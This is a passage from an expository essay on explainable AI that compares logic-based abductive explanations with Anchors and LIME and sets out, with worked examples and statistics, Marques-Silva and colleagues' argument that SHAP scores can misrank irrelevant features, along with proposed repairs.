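Many of the apparent failures therefore depended on combinations that the inferred rules exclude. Marques-Silva replies that tools of this kind still seem unlikely to make AI more trustworthy, and failure rates of up to about 40 per cent for Anchors and 60 per cent for LIME partly support him. The right figure probably lies between the two sets of results, because a check that ignores background knowledge counts impossible people as counterexamples, while a rule inferred from a limited dataset may exclude real but unusual people. The toad in the toy example was an ordinary row of the dataset, so no sound background rule would have excluded it.

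Later work in logic-based XAI repeats the general complaint. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) objects that Anchors guarantees neither correctness nor minimality, which is an accurate description of the tool.

### What a guarantee costs

For boosted trees of this size, the guarantee was practical to compute. In experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues, checking an anchor took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on average for four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds for german. Turning an incorrect anchor into an AXp took 8.26 seconds on german, and finding a smallest AXp took about a minute.

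Neural networks are much harder. The binarised networks in the counting study had only about 25 neurons per layer, but the formula for the adult network had 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Marques-Silva wrote in 2026 that the first experiments on plain AXps for neural networks were in 2019, with "no observable improvements since then". Anchors, by contrast, only has to run the model, and Ribeiro and colleagues used it on image classifiers and a translation system.

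One workaround is the distance-restricted AXp, which has to hold only for inputs within a chosen distance ε of the instance:

∀x ∈ 𝔽: [ ⋀ᵢ∈X (xᵢ = vᵢ) ∧ distance(x, v) ≤ ε ] → κ(x) = c

This brings the problem close to adversarial robustness, the study of whether small changes to an input can alter a prediction. A counterexample is then a nearby input that the model classifies differently, which robustness researchers already look for.

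The chosen distance can change the explanation. In the running example, the instance is (0,0,1,1), the prediction is 0, and distance is the number of features that differ. Within distance 1, only (0,1,1,1) has a different prediction, so {2} is the only AXp. Within distance 2, (1,0,1,0) also has a different prediction, so {2} is no longer sufficient. The AXps are then {1,2} and {2,4}, the same as for the whole feature space.

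Distance-restricted AXps allow no exceptions within their range, whereas Anchors does. But they don't have to hold over the whole feature space, which is the requirement that so many anchors failed. An anchor that fails only at distant inputs would pass the restricted test.

A second alternative does not need the model's internal structure. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) describes sample-based explanations, which he developed with Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez in 2025. The definitions of AXp and CXp stay the same, except that a sample of inputs and predictions replaces the feature space. In his example, the sample contains seven of the sixteen possible inputs, and the instance is (1,1,1,1), with the prediction 1.

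| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Prediction | Features that differ from the instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |

Each row with prediction 0 gives a set of features whose change alters the prediction. The smallest of these sets, {1,2} and {1,4}, are the CXps, and the other two sets contain them. An AXp must share a feature with each CXp because the two kinds of explanation are dual, so the AXps are {1} and {2,4}.

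There can be no more CXps than rows in the sample, so one can find all of them in polynomial time. One can also find one AXp in polynomial time, but finding a smallest AXp is still NP-hard. The sample can be the training data or the results of any number of new runs of the model.

However, the guarantee covers only the sample. {2,4} passes because the instance is the only sampled row in which features 2 and 4 are both 1. If the model predicts 0 at 0111, which is not in the sample, {2,4} is not sufficient over the feature space, and the test applied to Anchors would mark it as incorrect. More sampling reduces this risk but cannot remove it while any matching input remains untested, because two models can agree on every sampled input and differ on the next. Ignatiev conjectured that model-agnostic heuristics are inherently liable to be incorrect, and the same limit applies to sample-based AXps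 when judged over the whole feature space. Unlike Anchors, they do provide certainty about a known set of inputs. On the animal dataset, they would have ruled out the pit viper's anchor because of the toad.

Even a full logical guarantee depends on correct software. A solver can produce a proof that others can check independently, but the proof covers only the formula, so it would not reveal a mistake in translating the model into logic. Marques-Silva acknowledges that publicly available logic-based explainers can contain bugs. He cites a 2025 case study he wrote with Huang, Izza and Ignatiev on one such explainer, PyXAI, and mentions early work on certifying these tools.

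## Do Shapley values show which features matter?

The third belief Marques-Silva rejects is that Shapley values measure how much each feature matters. Lloyd Shapley published the rule behind them in 1953. The best-known tool that applies it to machine-learning models is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. People commonly take the size of a feature's score to be its importance for the prediction.

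### How the scores work

Shapley's rule starts from a characteristic function, which assigns a payoff to every group of players. In XAI the players are features. The payoff for a set S is the model's average output when the features in S keep the instance's values and the others vary:

φ(S) = the average of κ(x) over all x ∈ 𝔽 with xᵢ = vᵢ for every i ∈ S

Marques-Silva counts every point equally in this average. With m features, the score of feature i is

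Sv(i) = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ φ(S ∪ {i}) − φ(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when the features join one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the change in the payoff when feature i joins S. The score is therefore the feature's average contribution over all possible orders. The exact value is the SHAP score, which the SHAP software estimates.

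Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms, two of which matter here. The scores must add up to the difference between the payoff for all features and the payoff for none, and a feature that adds nothing to any group's payoff, called a null player, must score zero.

### The standard for judging a score

The axioms are rules for dividing a payoff and don't refer to explanations, so Marques-Silva needs a separate standard of importance to test the scores. He takes it from feature selection, arguing that a feature should receive no importance if no feature-selection method could pick it. With AXps as the method, a feature should score zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

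Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, had already argued for this premise. Once the features of any AXp are fixed, an irrelevant feature can take any value without affecting the prediction. By Occam's razor, there is then no reason to mention it. The 2023 overview lists five ways in which scores can violate the standard, comparing their sizes without regard to sign:

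- I1: an irrelevant feature has a score other than zero.
- I2: an irrelevant feature has a larger score than a relevant one.
- I3: a relevant feature has a score of zero.
- I4: at the same instance, an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score and a relevant feature scores zero.
- I5: an irrelevant feature has the largest score of all.

### The main counterexample

One of Marques-Silva's examples has four yes-or-no features. The function outputs 1 at 0111, 1011 and 1101, and 0 at the other thirteen points. The prediction to be explained is the 0 at 1111.

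Fixing features 1, 2 and 3 at 1 leaves only 1110 and 1111, and the output is 0 at both, so {1,2,3} is sufficient. Changing any one of them alone gives one of the points with output 1. Every sufficient set therefore contains all three, so {1,2,3} is the only AXp and feature 4 is irrelevant.

The score of feature 4 depends on how the average output changes when it joins each of the eight sets of other features.

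| Set before feature 4 joins | Average output before | Average output after | Change | Weight of each set | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 | 1/4 | 3/64 |
| {1}, {2} and {3} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 4/64 |
| {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 4/64 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

The total is 11/64, or about 0.17. All four scores must add up to 0 − 3/16, and features 1, 2 and 3 play identical roles, so each gets −23/192, or about −0.12. The only irrelevant feature therefore has the largest score, which is issue I5.

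The function worked through at the start, with the instance (0,0,1,1), shows I4. Its scores are −0.125, −0.333, 0.083 and 0, so irrelevant feature 3 gets some credit and relevant feature 4 gets none. (One table in the 2023 paper drops the minus sign from the second score.)

### How common the violations are

Huang and Marques-Silva checked I1 to I4 on every Boolean function of four variables. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) added I5 and excluded the two constant functions, leaving 65,534 functions with sixteen instances each.

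| Issue | Functions with at least one case | Share of functions | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| I1 | 65,320 | 99.67% | 781,696 |
| I2 | 40,448 | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| I3 | 7,800 | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| I4 | 2,592 | 3.96% | 5,728 |
| I5 | 1,248 | 1.90% | 1,664 |

The table counts a function if even one of its sixteen instances shows the issue, so the issues affect a much smaller share of instances than of functions. I2 affects at most about 10 per cent of the 1,048,544 instances, and I5 affects about one in 630. The count also gives equal weight to every possible truth table, most of which are nothing like a trained model.

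Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that the violations also occur in models with more than four features. To produce I5 with four or more features, they start from a function that outputs 1 only at points that differ from the instance in exactly one feature, then add a feature that must be 1 for the output to be 1. The main counterexample is the smallest case of this construction.

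The proofs show that such functions exist at every size, but they give little information about how common they are. For I1, the proved minimum is roughly the square root of the number of functions. With four features, that minimum is about 250, but the actual number, from a full count, is 65,320.

### Should an irrelevant feature score zero?

None of these cases violates a Shapley axiom. In the main counterexample, fixing feature 4 at 1 doubles the average output from 0.1875 to 0.375, because all three points with output 1 have feature 4 at 1. Adding feature 4 raises the payoff of seven of the eight possible sets of other features, so it is not a null player, and any rule that averages these contributions must give it a positive score.

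The conflict arises because relevance and SHAP scores measure different things. Relevance depends only on the AXps, whereas a SHAP score measures how much knowing the feature's value changes the expected output, and in which direction. Feature 4 has a positive score because its value makes an output of 1 more likely, which counts against the prediction of 0.

That information can be useful. If feature 4 were 0, the output would be 0 regardless of the other features. Someone at (1,1,1,1) who wants an output of 1 can get it by changing feature 1, 2 or 3, but only because feature 4 is already 1. Feature 4 appears in no CXp because it never has to change, but the person still needs it to stay at 1.

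Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate the appeal to signs and reject it, arguing that feature 4 plays no role in setting or changing the prediction. They also found cases in 11.65 per cent of functions where an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one of the same sign. But requiring the same sign reduces the number of I2 cases from 105,184 to 11,776, so most of the apparent misrankings depend on ignoring the sign, which a reader of SHAP scores would normally see.

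The premise counts more strongly against how people have promoted the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of zero. If "influence" means any effect on the average output, this claim is just the null-player axiom. If it means the power to keep or change the predicted class, starting from the given instance, the counterexamples refute the claim. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) concedes that the 2010 paper does not formally define "influence" and claims a refutation only under the word's ordinary meaning.

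### The authors' replies

Critics of the earlier papers had objected that feature attribution and feature selection might be unrelated measures of importance. One reply in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* uses adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs that get a different prediction. For features with discrete values, Huang and Marques-Silva measure distance by the number of features changed. They prove that the relevant features are exactly those that appear in some minimal set of changes that alters the prediction.

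This adds less support than it seems to, because such a minimal set of changes is a CXp, and the features in CXps are the relevant ones by duality. The result restates relevance in the terms of robustness research, which may persuade readers who care about adversarial examples, but it doesn't give a second, independent standard that SHAP scores fail.

Their other reply uses examples that don't depend on a theory of explanation. One is a decision tree with three yes-or-no features. If feature 1 is 1, the tree predicts class 1. Otherwise, it predicts class 3 if features 2 and 3 differ and class 0 if they match. When all three features are 1, the tree predicts class 1, and only changing feature 1 can alter that prediction. But feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, while features 2 and 3 have values of −1/8 each. Huang and Marques-Silva write that it would "mystify" them if such values could be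 interpreted in a way that wasn't misleading.

The example depends on treating class labels as quantities. If class 3 is renamed class 2, the tree separates the inputs exactly as before, but feature 1, the decisive one, moves from last place to first, with a score of 1/6 against −1/12 for each of the other two. This is a good reason not to average arbitrary class numbers, but it is not an objection to scores computed from a probability or a price.

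Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, acknowledge that such examples could seem artificial, and turn to regression models, whose outputs are real numbers. Their simplest model has two yes-or-no features and a positive number α that one can choose freely:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 − 6α |
| 0 | 1 | 1 + 2α |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
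| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1,1) the output is 1. It stays at 1 as long as feature 1 does, whatever the value of feature 2, and it changes if feature 1 becomes 0. Yet feature 1 has a Shapley value of 0, while feature 2 has a Shapley value of α, which can be arbitrarily large.

Feature 1's Shapley value is zero because its contributions in the two possible orders have equal weight and cancel. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average output by α, from 1 − α to 1. Fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average by α, from 1 + α to 1.

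This is the strongest counterexample because it does not need the premise about AXps. Feature 1 affects the average output in both orders, so it has an effect by the SHAP score's own measure, but its score does not reflect that effect. The null-player axiom guarantees that a feature with no effect scores zero, but not that a feature scoring zero has no effect. Štrumbelj and Kononenko were therefore wrong to claim that the axioms ensure that "any effect" of a feature shows up in its contribution. Létoffé and colleagues prove that similar failures occur in models whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate (Lipschitz continuity) and in arbitrarily smooth models.

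Huang and Marques-Silva also examined two published decision trees to show that the problem is not confined to invented functions. They found I2 in 151 of 768 instances for a tree that diagnoses meningitis, and in 82 of 486 instances for a textbook tree that classifies fruit as ripe or unripe. In models built from five public datasets, I2 occurred in 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of the instances tested.

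In one case from the meningitis tree, the patient has no petechiae, which are small spots of bleeding under the skin. The prediction has two AXps, one with age and vomiting, the other with age and place of residence. Petechiae appear in neither, so they are irrelevant, yet they score −0.143, while vomiting and residence score 0.045 each. For another patient, the presence of petechiae alone is sufficient for the same prediction. Their absence here is therefore evidence against the predicted class, and the negative score reflects this. That information is useful to a doctor who wants to know which findings point away from the prediction, though not to one who wants only the shortest sufficient reason.

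### Changing the payoff

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explainability "fundamentally flawed". In *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva narrowed the criticism to the characteristic function and kept Shapley's rule. They replaced the average output with a payoff of 1 for every sufficient set of features and 0 for every other set.

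In the main counterexample, only {1,2,3} and {1,2,3,4} are sufficient. The last of features 1, 2 and 3 to join completes the set and is credited with the payoff. Each is equally likely to be last, so the scores are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. For the first function, whose AXps are {1,2} and {2,4}, the same method gives 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6. This calculation is the Shapley–Shubik index from political science, which measures voting power by how often a voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

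Létoffé and colleagues prove that the new score is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant. Adding a feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out. An irrelevant feature never completes a sufficient set, so its score is zero. The new scores also do not depend on how the classes are numbered.

The repair has drawbacks. A set of features that fixes the prediction at 99 per cent of the matching points has a payoff of zero, the same as a set that barely affects it. The scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that a feature counts against the prediction. And because the new payoff comes from the definition of sufficiency, it agrees with relevance by construction, so the agreement is not evidence that relevance is the right standard.

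The new scores are also harder to compute. Polynomial-time algorithms can compute exact SHAP scores for d-DNNFs, a family of Boolean circuits that can represent decision trees, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for the same circuits. A score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would settle that question, so an efficient method for computing it on all d-DNNFs would imply P = NP. Huang and Marques-Silva used this argument in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* to doubt that anyone could repair SHAP scores efficiently. Létoffé and colleagues confirm that their new scores are NP-hard to compute for d-DNNFs.

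They also propose a change that takes less computation, in which the value of each set of features is the probability that the prediction stays the same. Their modified tool, sSHAP, feeds this quantity to the existing SHAP software and adds almost no running time. On six small trees with numbered classes, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 4 to 15 instances per tree, and sSHAP did so in none. But the change has almost no effect on a model with only two classes. In the main counterexample it only reverses the signs, giving about 0.12 for features 1, 2 and 3 and −0.17 for feature 4. Feature 4, which is irrelevant, still has the largest score in absolute value, although the signs are easier to read because a negative score now means the feature counts against the prediction.

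SHAP's estimates can also differ from the exact SHAP scores, and changing the payoff does not fix this. When Huang and Marques-Silva compared the two on models built from six small datasets, SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores for only 3.53 per cent of 3,200 instances. A user of SHAP may therefore see a misleading ranking even if the exact scores would have been reliable.
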